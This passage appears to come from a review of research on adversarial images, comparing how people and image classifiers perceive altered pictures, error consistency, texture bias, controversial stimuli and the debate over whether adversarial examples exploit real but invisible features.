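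Both teams accept that agreement was above chance on the original images, and the reanalysis puts it at about 10%, against 2% by chance, with 48 labels. They disagree about what this shows. The results do not support Zhou and Firestone's claim that human intuition is "a surprisingly reliable guide to machine (mis)classification", because people missed the network's label about nine times in ten with 48 labels and hardly beat chance when the alternatives were plausible. The results do support the weaker claim that some fooling images contain colours or shapes that help people rule out unlikely labels, and that a few, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", look like the object.

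Dujmović and colleagues also overreach when they conclude that people and networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. They chose the misleading alternatives by eye, and for the experiment with ten networks they removed images that showed the labelled object. These are sensible ways to build a hard test, but such a test cannot establish how much people and networks typically agree. They also acknowledge that some adversarial images fail to transfer between two networks that work similarly.

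Neither team let participants answer "none of these", which is what the oracle would say about a meaningless pattern. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anybody taking it for one. A participant who picks "bagel" for the golden blob may only mean that it looks more like a bagel than like any of the other options. A network that labels the blob "bagel" with 99% confidence has still made a mistake. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda photograph, even if "gibbon" were one of only two choices.

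### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues went on to test much smaller alterations, with ε between 2 and 16, and let people look for as long as they liked. An unhurried person who sees one slightly altered omelette will call it an omelette, so asking for its category would reveal nothing. Instead, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Three experiments used different pairs:

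| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Choices above 50% | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 3–5 points | One version may just be sharper |
| 3 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same alteration mirrored left to right | 396 | 5–7 points | One version may look more distorted |
| 4 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5–7 points | The question hardly makes sense |

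The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average shift towards the answer the networks predicted. The shift grew with ε but was already detectable at ε = 2.

The mirrored pattern in experiment 3 serves the same purpose as the upside-down pattern in experiment 1 but is a stricter control. The left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom, so a mirrored alteration still fits the picture fairly well. The unmirrored versions looked more distorted to people, but in a further check, distortion did not explain their choices.

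Experiment 4 is the most convincing of the three. Participants' choices between the same two versions of an image changed depending on whether they were asked which looked more like a cat or more like a truck. A preference for the sharper or less distorted picture would have produced the same choice for both questions.

The bias is still tiny. At ε = 2 in experiment 4, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network that had played no part in making the alterations did so 85.3% of the time. If a share s of choices follow the alteration and the rest are coin tosses, the predicted choice occurs with probability

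p = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2p − 1.

This gives 4% for people and about 71% for the network. The networks were also poor at predicting which pictures would affect people most, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

An alteration can cause this kind of bias without coming close to changing what people call the object. Suppose we could score a person's impression of an omelette photograph as 0.90 for "omelette" and 0.02 for "cat", and the alteration raises the cat score to 0.03. A person asked which version looks more like a cat compares 0.03 with 0.02 and may choose the altered one. If asked to name the object instead, the same person compares 0.03 with 0.90 and says "omelette" for both versions.

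When the researchers had people classify single altered images, the participants made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. The experiments support the practice of copying the original label for photographs of this size (256 pixels across) and attacks of this kind. This support doesn't extend to the blurry 32-pixel images in robustness benchmarks, some of which people labelled differently after changes of 8 steps.

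A fifth experiment compared alterations from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, with alterations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it directly. When participants saw one of each, they tended to find the self-attention network's version more like the target category. Its alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people were more likely to choose a version with stronger edges. People may therefore be swayed partly by changes in outlines that they could see if they knew where to look.

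### Alterations that people see as another animal

Image alterations had much larger effects on people when they were designed using robustly trained networks, which are trained on altered images to keep their answers stable. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed images altered this way to 119 online participants. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern before or after it, and participants then chose one of nine animal categories.

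The team limited the total change instead of the change to each pixel. If Δ is the list of changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the limit was

‖Δ‖₂ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²) ≤ 30, with n = 150,528.

A change of size 30, spread evenly across an image, shifts each pixel value by about 20 of its 255 steps. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on the same measure, and people can still recognise an object under random noise of size 30 or less.

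At this limit, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, about 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal. The robustly trained networks found alterations that strongly affect people despite having no feedback. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested that networks without feedback might be unable to find the alterations that mislead unhurried people. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on an unusually brief glance.

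The limit of 30 is, however, ten times the one used to train the most effective network. With that network, people did not name the target animal in more than 10% of answers until the limit reached about 9, three times the training limit. People also needed changes roughly twice as large as a similar robust network did before they abandoned the original category equally often. The results therefore show that some fairly small changes alter what people see, but not that the limits used in ordinary robustness tests are too large.

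It is also unclear whether these people were misled. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label of the original photograph. But if most viewers see a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, one could equally say that the image now shows a bird. Participants also had to answer by pressing one of nine buttons, so they could not report a mixture, such as a dog with a beak.

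Later work has used similar methods to influence vision in other ways. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, altered photographs to raise the activity of chosen neurons in the visual cortex of three macaques. The changes to the photographs were nearly imperceptible, but in three examples the average increase was at least as large as the neuron site's normal range. The network predicted larger effects than the team measured. These results are evidence that slight alterations can strongly affect a brain, but the team recorded neurons and did not test whether the monkeys saw a different object. *L-WISE* (2024) describes the opposite use, strengthening the features of the correct category to help people learn to recognise it.

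Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits that networks found ambiguous, for example because one network classified the image as a 3 and another as a 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, after excluding 154 others who had failed attention checks. People disagreed about more than half of the images. Before further training, though, one network's uncertainty about an image barely correlated with people's (0.08). Training on the human answers raised the correlation to 0.74. The researchers then adapted networks to individual participants and used them to generate digits meant to be read differently by two particular people, which worked better than a random baseline. When people disagree about such a digit, there is no original image to show which reading is correct.

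Even if a network's altered images influence people, the network may not sort images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found large disagreements between people and robustly trained networks on images designed to expose such disagreements. They explain that robust training constrains a network's answers only for images close to natural photographs. The network can therefore respond to some of the same features as people but still draw different category boundaries.

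### Which viewer sets the standard?

One photograph from Elsayed and colleagues shows why this matters for scoring a classifier. It shows a spider that they had altered towards "snake". People who saw it briefly often answered "snake", while people with time to look could still recognise the spider. Suppose one classifier labels this image "snake" and another labels it "spider":

| Reference | Its label | Classifier that says "snake" | Classifier that says "spider" |
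|---|---|---|---|
| Many people's answer after a glance | Snake | Right | Wrong |
| A long look at the altered image | Spider | Wrong | Right |
| Someone who has seen the original | Spider | Wrong | Right |

The last two references, a long look and knowledge of the original image, agree only because the alteration left the spider recognisable. If a stronger alteration made people see a snake even after a long look, they would judge the first classifier correct, and only someone who had seen the original would still favour the second.

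Judgement at a glance is the worst choice of ground truth, because it would reward a classifier for repeating mistakes that people correct as soon as they have time. It is more useful as a level of performance to match, for instance when a car's vision system replaces a driver who has only a moment to react. Even then, the exact conditions matter, because studies of human performance have measured different abilities. The spider experiment showed images for 63 milliseconds, followed by patterns that interrupted processing, while the animal experiments showed images for 200 milliseconds without such patterns. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted photographs, gave its 19 human participants 2.5 seconds per image.

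Robust accuracy scores a classifier's answer on an altered image against the label of the original. This is reasonable if the goal is to identify what the image showed before it was altered, but the alteration may have removed the information needed to do so. Using the judgement of people who have looked at the altered image for a long time avoids this problem, because they and the classifier see the same image, though they can still be wrong about what was in front of the camera.

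A standard based on human judgement needs to specify the answer options as well as the viewing time. On the same 48 fooling images, people agreed with the network 74% of the time when choosing between two labels and 10% of the time when choosing among 48. A tester who wants to know what people see should therefore offer all the relevant categories, along with "none of these" and "not sure".

A tester can also use two of the references in turn. People first label the altered image with no time limit and without having seen the original, then see the original and label the altered image again. If they answer "spider" both times, a classifier that labels it "snake" has clearly made an error. If they change their answer from "snake" to "spider" after seeing the original, the classifier did as well as they did without it. The system that uses the classifier may still be unsafe, but the remedy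 is then a second camera or protection against tampering, because interpreting the same image better would not help.

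## Do people and networks draw category boundaries in the same places?

A classifier divides all possible images into regions, one per category, and a category boundary runs wherever a slight change to an image would switch the answer. A test set checks only a few thousand images, most of them ordinary photographs. A person and a network can therefore have the same accuracy but quite different boundaries. They may misclassify different photographs, or disagree about unusual images that the test set doesn't contain.

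Differences between human and network category boundaries matter in practice, even when error rates are equal. Suppose a network and a human inspector each miss 10% of the dangerous items in scanned luggage. The airport can plan for the network's misses if people also find those items hard to spot, such as a knife seen edge-on, but nobody will be watching for the network to miss items that look obvious to people.

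### Measuring shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure they call error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa applied to which images two observers get wrong, instead of to the answers they give. If the observers are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the images and make their mistakes independently, they will be both right or both wrong on a share

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

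Two observers who are each right on 90 of 100 images would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 88, κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Four of the ten images each observer misses are then the same, compared with one expected by chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two observers with equal accuracy, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the same agreement. In this example, one observer would have to copy a third of the answers.

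A high κ isn't always desirable. If the inspector and the network work together and either can stop a bag, a pair with κ = 0.33 lets through 4% of the dangerous items, compared with 1% if their mistakes are independent. A network that tends to make the same mistakes as a person is more predictable but less useful as a second check.

The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person calls a dog a cat and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

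### Texture and shape

People and networks may fail on different pictures because they rely on different cues. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures whose texture and shape came from different categories, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Four standard networks had correctly classified all the source pictures, so if one answered "elephant", it was not simply because it couldn't recognise the original cat.

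People saw each picture for less than a third of a second and chose one of 16 everyday categories. When their answer matched one of the two cues, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For the networks, the figure ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and it was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and many of the pictures seem to have been hard for both people and networks.

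The preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning overall shapes. Training ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet with every picture repainted in the style of a random painting raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%, without any change to its design. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a network trained on both versions and then further on the ordinary one reached 76.7%.

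In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency on the same conflicting pictures:

| Pair of observers | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The networks shared far more mistakes with each other than people did, and a design inspired by the brain made no difference.

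The low κ values for people and networks partly repeat the texture result. Calculating κ requires choosing a correct category for a cat with elephant skin, although participants had been told that there was no right or wrong answer. Whichever cue counts as correct, one side will be right much more often than the other, and Klein and colleagues stress that a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. If one observer is right on 90% of images and the other on 50%, they would agree on 50% by chance. They can agree on at most 60%, which happens when the weaker observer misses every image that the stronger one misses, so κ can be no higher than 0.2.

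Each line drawing has just one correct answer, and consistency between people and networks was close to zero on those too. The networks were also less accurate than people on the drawings, so the limit still applied. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, the more accurate networks were slightly less consistent with people. That comparison included only two people.

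### Larger and newer models

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and pictures with added noise. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that limited further processing. Six of the networks show how loosely accuracy and human-like mistakes are related:

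| Network | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
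| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 networks and clearly beat people who saw each picture only briefly. Its mistakes were hardly more similar to theirs than AlexNet's were, but its higher accuracy also limited how high its similarity score could be.

More training data helped on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting cues. People were more accurate than the networks on these pictures, and the networks that came closest to human accuracy also made the most human-like mistakes. This may be partly arithmetic, because the highest κ a network can reach rises as its accuracy approaches that of people. On the other twelve sets, where the best networks were already more accurate than people, more accurate networks were no more consistent with people.

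A network's training pictures seem to affect its mistakes more than its design does. On outline drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a repainted copy of ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.10.

Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 scores on many random resamples of the answers to see how much the scores would vary by chance. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with any network. But every network's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so it is unclear from these data whether BiT-M makes more human-like mistakes than the adversarially trained ResNet-50. With 400 images, the uncertainty for a single pair of observers spans about 0.2, which is roughly the whole difference between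 people and networks. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, at a difficulty where accuracy is around 75%.

Later designs may have come closer. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos of classifiers built from text-to-image generators. These classifiers had a human-like preference for shape and were nearly as accurate as people on altered pictures, and their mistakes corresponded strongly with people's.

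Comparisons of this kind seem to be scarce for the multimodal language models of 2025 and 2026, which process text and images together. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) examines a decade of models that describe scenes in words. Recognition errors fell over time, and the multimodal models rarely left out relevant objects that they had recognised. In one remaining error, a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun. We can't tell from the falling error rates whether people also misread the scenes that the models still get wrong.

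### Images that only the network recognises

Another way to compare boundaries is to look for images that a network groups together and people don't. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. In 2023, Feather and colleagues applied the idea to networks. They took the activations that a natural image produces at some layer of a network and searched for a different image that produces nearly the same ones. Later layers receive nearly the same input for both images, so the network treats them as equal, but people often cannot recognise the second image.

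Reznik and colleagues report that, in the study, people's recognition of one network's metamers closely tracked recognition by other networks. When people fail to recognise a network's metamers, other networks tend to fail too, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, requires only the label to stay the same, not the activations. His method reverses the usual robustness test by looking for an image x′ with

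‖x′ − x‖ > ε and f(x′) = y,

so the change must be larger than the bound and the network f must keep its original, correct label y. On CIFAR-10, he used changes of size 16, equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 74 of its 255 steps. Objects dissolved into coloured noise, while the network kept its label with almost complete confidence. Adversarial training, which makes networks resist small changes, did not reduce the attack's success. Detectors that rely on the network's own confidence flagged none of the images. A detector that compared activations with those of ordinary images flagged all of them, until Borji designed the images to evade it too.

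The evidence about people is thin, because only five took part. For larger numbers, Borji used a second network in place of human viewers. It still labelled 48.5% of the images correctly, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. Random noise of the same size reduced its accuracy to about 15%, so the altered images had kept some trace of the object. These images also don't count as invariance errors as Tramèr and colleagues defined them, because no other category has become correct. A classifier that cannot answer "none of these" has to return some label for coloured noise, and the original label is as good as any, so the real fault is that the classifier is nearly certain of it.

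### Images that split two classifiers

A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two classifiers confidently disagree about it. If people see one thing in it, at least one of the classifiers must disagree with them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in 2020 with digits and small photographs. When an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. But images built to make two adversarially trained networks disagree were often unrecognisable, so people's answers to them meant little.

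Reznik and colleagues solved this by restricting the search to images that BigGAN, a program that generates pictures of ImageNet categories, could produce. They used four adversarially trained classifiers, two convolutional and two built on self-attention. For two classifiers f and g, and two categories A and B, they looked for an image x that makes

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

as small as possible. The sum approaches zero only when f is nearly certain of A and g is nearly certain of B. An evolutionary search tried 22 generator inputs at a time, shifted towards the ones that scored best, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds. Four classifiers form six pairs, and eight categories, among them lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship, form 56 ordered pairs. Keeping the three most controversial images for each combination gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

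Sixty people each judged 168 of these without a time limit, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two categories that the classifiers disagreed about and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well different predictors matched individual participants' choices:

| Predictor | Match with participants |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images built to split them | 48.6–51.3% |
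| The majority of the other nine participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same four classifiers, on images built to split other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, average | 67.3% |
| Another participant, average | 81.3% |

Confusion among participants can't explain the classifiers' poor results. Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the four classifiers matched it only 45.3–54.5% of the time. On choices that participants called certain, the classifiers matched 48.0–52.6% of the time, compared with about 93% for the majority vote of the other participants, which serves as a human noise ceiling.

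A second score gave more weight to confident answers, with 1 for perfect correspondence and 0 for none. The two convolutional classifiers scored 0.10 and 0.15, slightly better than chance. The other two did not differ reliably from zero.

### Was the result built into the images?

The experiment's design largely determined this result. The two classifiers in each pair give opposite answers to every image, and participants could choose only between those two answers, so each choice matches exactly one classifier. The percentages of choices matching each classifier must therefore add up to 100 for any pair. Because all four classifiers appear in equally many pairs, their average has to be 50% whatever people answer. The same arithmetic applies to the unanimous and confident answers, so they add less evidence than they seem to. They do confirm that a robust classifier contradicted all ten people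 on each unanimous image.

None of the four classifiers matched people's judgements reliably better than the others. For each pair, people sided with one classifier between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time, and no pair differed reliably from an even split. Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to show that the experiment would have detected a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do. They generated answers for 60 simulated participants from one classifier's predictions, adding enough randomness to match the real participants' level of disagreement. That classifier matched 85.5–87.9% of the answers on its own images, which would leave the other three with about 38% on average.

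The simulation rules out the objection that a good score was impossible, but it doesn't measure how often the classifiers disagree with people. If two classifiers each contradicted people on 1% of images, and never on the same ones, each would match people on half of the images that split them. The same would be true if each contradicted people on 20% of images. The search found near-certain disagreements for every combination of categories it tried, so such images are easy to make, but this doesn't show how often a camera would produce one.

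Selecting images by where one observer fails has misled researchers before. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a study by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred pictures until most people could no longer recognise them. With the last crop or blur, the share of people who recognised the picture fell by 0.71, while machine recognition fell by 0.14. The team concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. But when a later study used a machine to select the pictures, the drop was moderately large for the network and small for people. People and the network each seemed especially sensitive on pictures chosen for their own failures.

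Giving participants only two answers causes the same problem as in the experiments with fooling images, because people can pick the label that fits better without thinking that either is right. An ambiguous shape with something like wheels looks more like a race car than a lion, and a participant can be certain of that, so the confidence ratings are only a partial check. The classifiers had to assign near-certain probability to their target category out of all 1,000 ImageNet categories, but the comparison with people used only which of the two categories the classifiers scored higher.

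The comparison is also one-sided, because researchers can search for images that exploit a particular classifier's weaknesses but not a particular person's. A single search could test up to 11,000 candidate images on a classifier, far more than anyone would be willing to judge. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may also have hidden weaknesses. Wei and colleagues took a step towards finding them by generating digits to make two particular participants disagree, but they used networks adapted to those participants rather than a direct search.

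The 17 further classifiers give a fairer comparison, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the images. These classifiers agreed with participants 14 percentage points less often than participants agreed with each other (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Their agreement was a little over halfway from chance (50%) to the human level. The comparison may still understate how well they match people on unselected images, because images that exploit one robust classifier may also be unusually hard for others. All 17 are robust ImageNet classifiers like the original four, and several have similar designs. Testing them on random images from the same generator would show how much of the 14-point gap comes from the selection.

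For security, however, the targeted result is the relevant one, even though it exaggerates how differently people and networks see ordinary images. An attacker has no reason to test a classifier fairly, and anyone who can query it thousands of times and see its output probabilities can run this kind of search without knowing its internal settings.

### Robustness as a sign of human-like vision

Gaziv and colleagues gave good reason to expect robust classifiers to classify images more as people do. They used these classifiers to design alterations that changed what people saw, whereas alterations designed with ordinary networks had failed to do so. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, networks with stronger adversarial training relied more on shape and less on texture. Error consistency with people also rose, from 0.178 for a ResNet-50 without such training to 0.240 for the most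 strongly trained version. But another ResNet-50 without adversarial training scored 0.208, so about half of the rise could be ordinary variation between networks.

On pictures altered in other ways, the same training lowered the networks' accuracy from 54.5% to 50.1%. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees, which hardly affects people, caused a 50% drop in accuracy. This fits the point that adversarial training constrains a classifier only near natural photographs. For the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used, "near" meant within 4 of 255 steps per pixel value, and the generated images lie beyond that.

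Reznik and colleagues found no reliable relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people among the 17 further classifiers, but with so few classifiers they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also tested no ordinary networks, so their study doesn't show whether adversarial training moves a classifier's boundaries towards people's or away from them. The 2020 study of digits and small photographs suggests that it moves them closer. The evidence supports treating robustness as a weak sign that a classifier is closer to human vision than an ordinary one is, but gives no reason to think it is close.

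A developer who claims that a classifier labels images as people do should therefore test the claim with two sets of images. The first set should contain images built so that the classifier and a comparable one label them differently. These will reveal clear disagreements with people, provided that viewers can answer "neither". The second set should be a random sample from the setting where the classifier will be used, which is needed to estimate how common such disagreements are. For example, a car maker might find many generated images that its classifier labels a lorry and people label a frog, but the random sample is more likely to reveal that the classifier also mislabels lorries at dusk.

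## If a network uses a pattern people cannot see, which of them is wrong?

A network that disagrees with people about an image may be using a pattern people cannot see. If the pattern has nothing to do with what the image shows, the network is wrong. But the pattern may carry real information that people have missed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that standard image datasets contain many faint patterns that predict the label, and that networks are easy to fool because they rely on these patterns.

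They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero over the dataset. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a useful, non-robust feature satisfies

𝔼[ y · f(x) ] > 0, but 𝔼[ min over allowed Δ of y · f(x + Δ) ] < 0.

Suppose a measure of ear shape averages 0.8 in favour of the right class, and an allowed change can lower it by at most 0.1. It still favours the right class after the change, so it is robust. If a faint texture averages 0.3 and an allowed change can lower it by 0.9, an attacker can make it favour the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it rewards a network for using both features.

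### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the faint patterns are useful on their own. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the correctly labelled training pictures.
2. Alter each picture slightly so that this network puts it in the next class on the list. A dog becomes a "frog", for example, and a frog becomes a "horse".
3. Give the altered picture the new class as its label.
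4. Train a second network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. Test the second network on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

The total change to a picture, ‖Δ‖₂, was at most 0.5. Spread evenly, that would shift each pixel value by about 2 on a 255-step scale, so people still see a dog and think the label "frog" is a mistake.

The second network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test pictures, where guessing would get 10%. If it had learned from the visible content, it would have answered with the next class on the list, such as "frog" for a dog or "horse" for a frog, but it did so for only 16.2%. It had mostly learned from the faint patterns, even though the visible content of every training picture pointed to another answer. When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the second network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures.

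As a control, they repeated the procedure with a robustly trained network making the alterations. The second network then got only 5.8% right and gave the next class for 65.5%. Changes of this size rarely alter a robust network's answer, so the pictures contained few faint patterns to learn from.

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet pictures into nine animal groups. The Restricted ImageNet scores are higher, at 87.9% for random classes and 64.4% for the fixed shift, but 118 of its 203 original categories are dog breeds. If each category has equally many test pictures, a program that always answered "dog" would score 58%.

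### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also contained weak traces of visible features. He trained a simple classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, using only ten features that he could prove were robust. With random classes, it got 23.5% of ordinary pictures right, so visible features explain at least part of the 63.3%. With the fixed shift, it got 6.8%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result seems to come from non-robust features.

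Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed alterations that fool one network and leave others unaffected. Each step pushed the chosen network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one. These alterations worked on the chosen network 99.3% of the time, but on a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary attack of the same size. He then repeated the relabelling experiment:

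| How the training pictures were altered | True label | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, size 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Attack on a robust network, size 0.5 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary attack, size 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Attack that spares other networks, size 2.5 (Nakkiran) | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The columns give the share of ordinary test pictures for which the second network chose each answer. In the last row, the network learned the misleading visible scheme and almost nothing useful from the alterations. Nakkiran calls such adversarial examples bugs, meaning quirks of one network that reflect nothing in the data. He concludes that some adversarial examples are bugs and others use useful patterns, and that ordinary attacks happen to find the useful patterns.

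He also built a task with no faint patterns to exploit. The pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule could tell the dark pictures from the light ones even if an attacker shifted every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A network that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test picture after a shift of 0.01.

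In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that bugs exist and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a network that uses every helpful pattern would still be easy to fool. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this claim.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the alterations were needed. He trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label the training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures and their wrong labels got 49.7% of the test pictures right. In another experiment, he used a network trained to read digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these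 labels read real digits with 91% accuracy.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which a second network learns what the first has learned by training on its answers. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network can learn something useful this way only if the first had learned it. They suggest, for instance, that the first network labelled a horse on grass "frog" because it had learned that frogs often appear against green, a helpful but unreliable rule. They also point out that Nakkiran's pictures match the first network's answers just as well, yet a second network trained on them learns nothing useful.

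Wallace shows that learning from wrong labels is weaker evidence of invisible patterns than it first appears, because visible cues such as a green background can produce the same effect. This objection applies less to the fixed-shift result, because the visible cues in that case point to the wrong class.

### Useful to one kind of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a pattern should count as useful only if it helps under several kinds of training. They tested training on labels and three methods that don't use labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. For each method, they divided a network's accuracy with one kind of feature by its accuracy with complete pictures, then took the lowest of the four values. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features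 0.307. Attacks transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods.

These results are evidence against the idea that non-robust features are as informative as visible ones. They don't show that non-robust features are worthless, because the test put faint patterns at a disadvantage. Each picture in the non-robust set looked like a randomly chosen training picture, with the useful pattern hidden in it. A method that learns without labels, such as by filling in missing patches, is likely to learn the visible content, which in this set was unrelated to the label.

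Another line of work looks for the cause inside the network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study what happens when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature j then has a direction vⱼ, and the directions cannot all be at right angles. If aⱼ is the strength of feature j, the network's reading of it is

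reading of j = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

With three features in two dimensions, for example, the directions can be 120 degrees apart, which makes each product vⱼ · vᵢ equal to −0.5. Raising one feature by 0.4 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.2 each, though those two have not changed. An attacker can add up many such side effects.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the correct class after every attack without asking anyone. The attacks followed the directions predicted from the side effects, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where random directions score 0. When separately trained networks arranged their features in similar ways, attacks transferred between them up to 98% of the time, compared with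 5% when the arrangements differed.

Engstrom and colleagues treat an attack's transfer between networks as a sign that it exploits a predictive pattern in the data. This evidence is weaker because attacks can also transfer when networks share a side effect of how they compress the data. Stevinson and colleagues describe this explanation as complementing the one by Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the crowding of features that results from compression may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but write that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

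### Signal, noise or artefact

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) objects to sorting patterns into only signal and noise. He adds a third kind, the artefact, which observation creates but which can still help predict something. A lens flare in a photograph, for instance, shows where the light source is, although nobody at the scene would see the flare.

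Buckner recalls that when he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees on one cycling route gave him migraine auras, which are jagged disturbances of vision. He had them nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day. The aura was still a product of his brain, and treating it would not have changed the forest.

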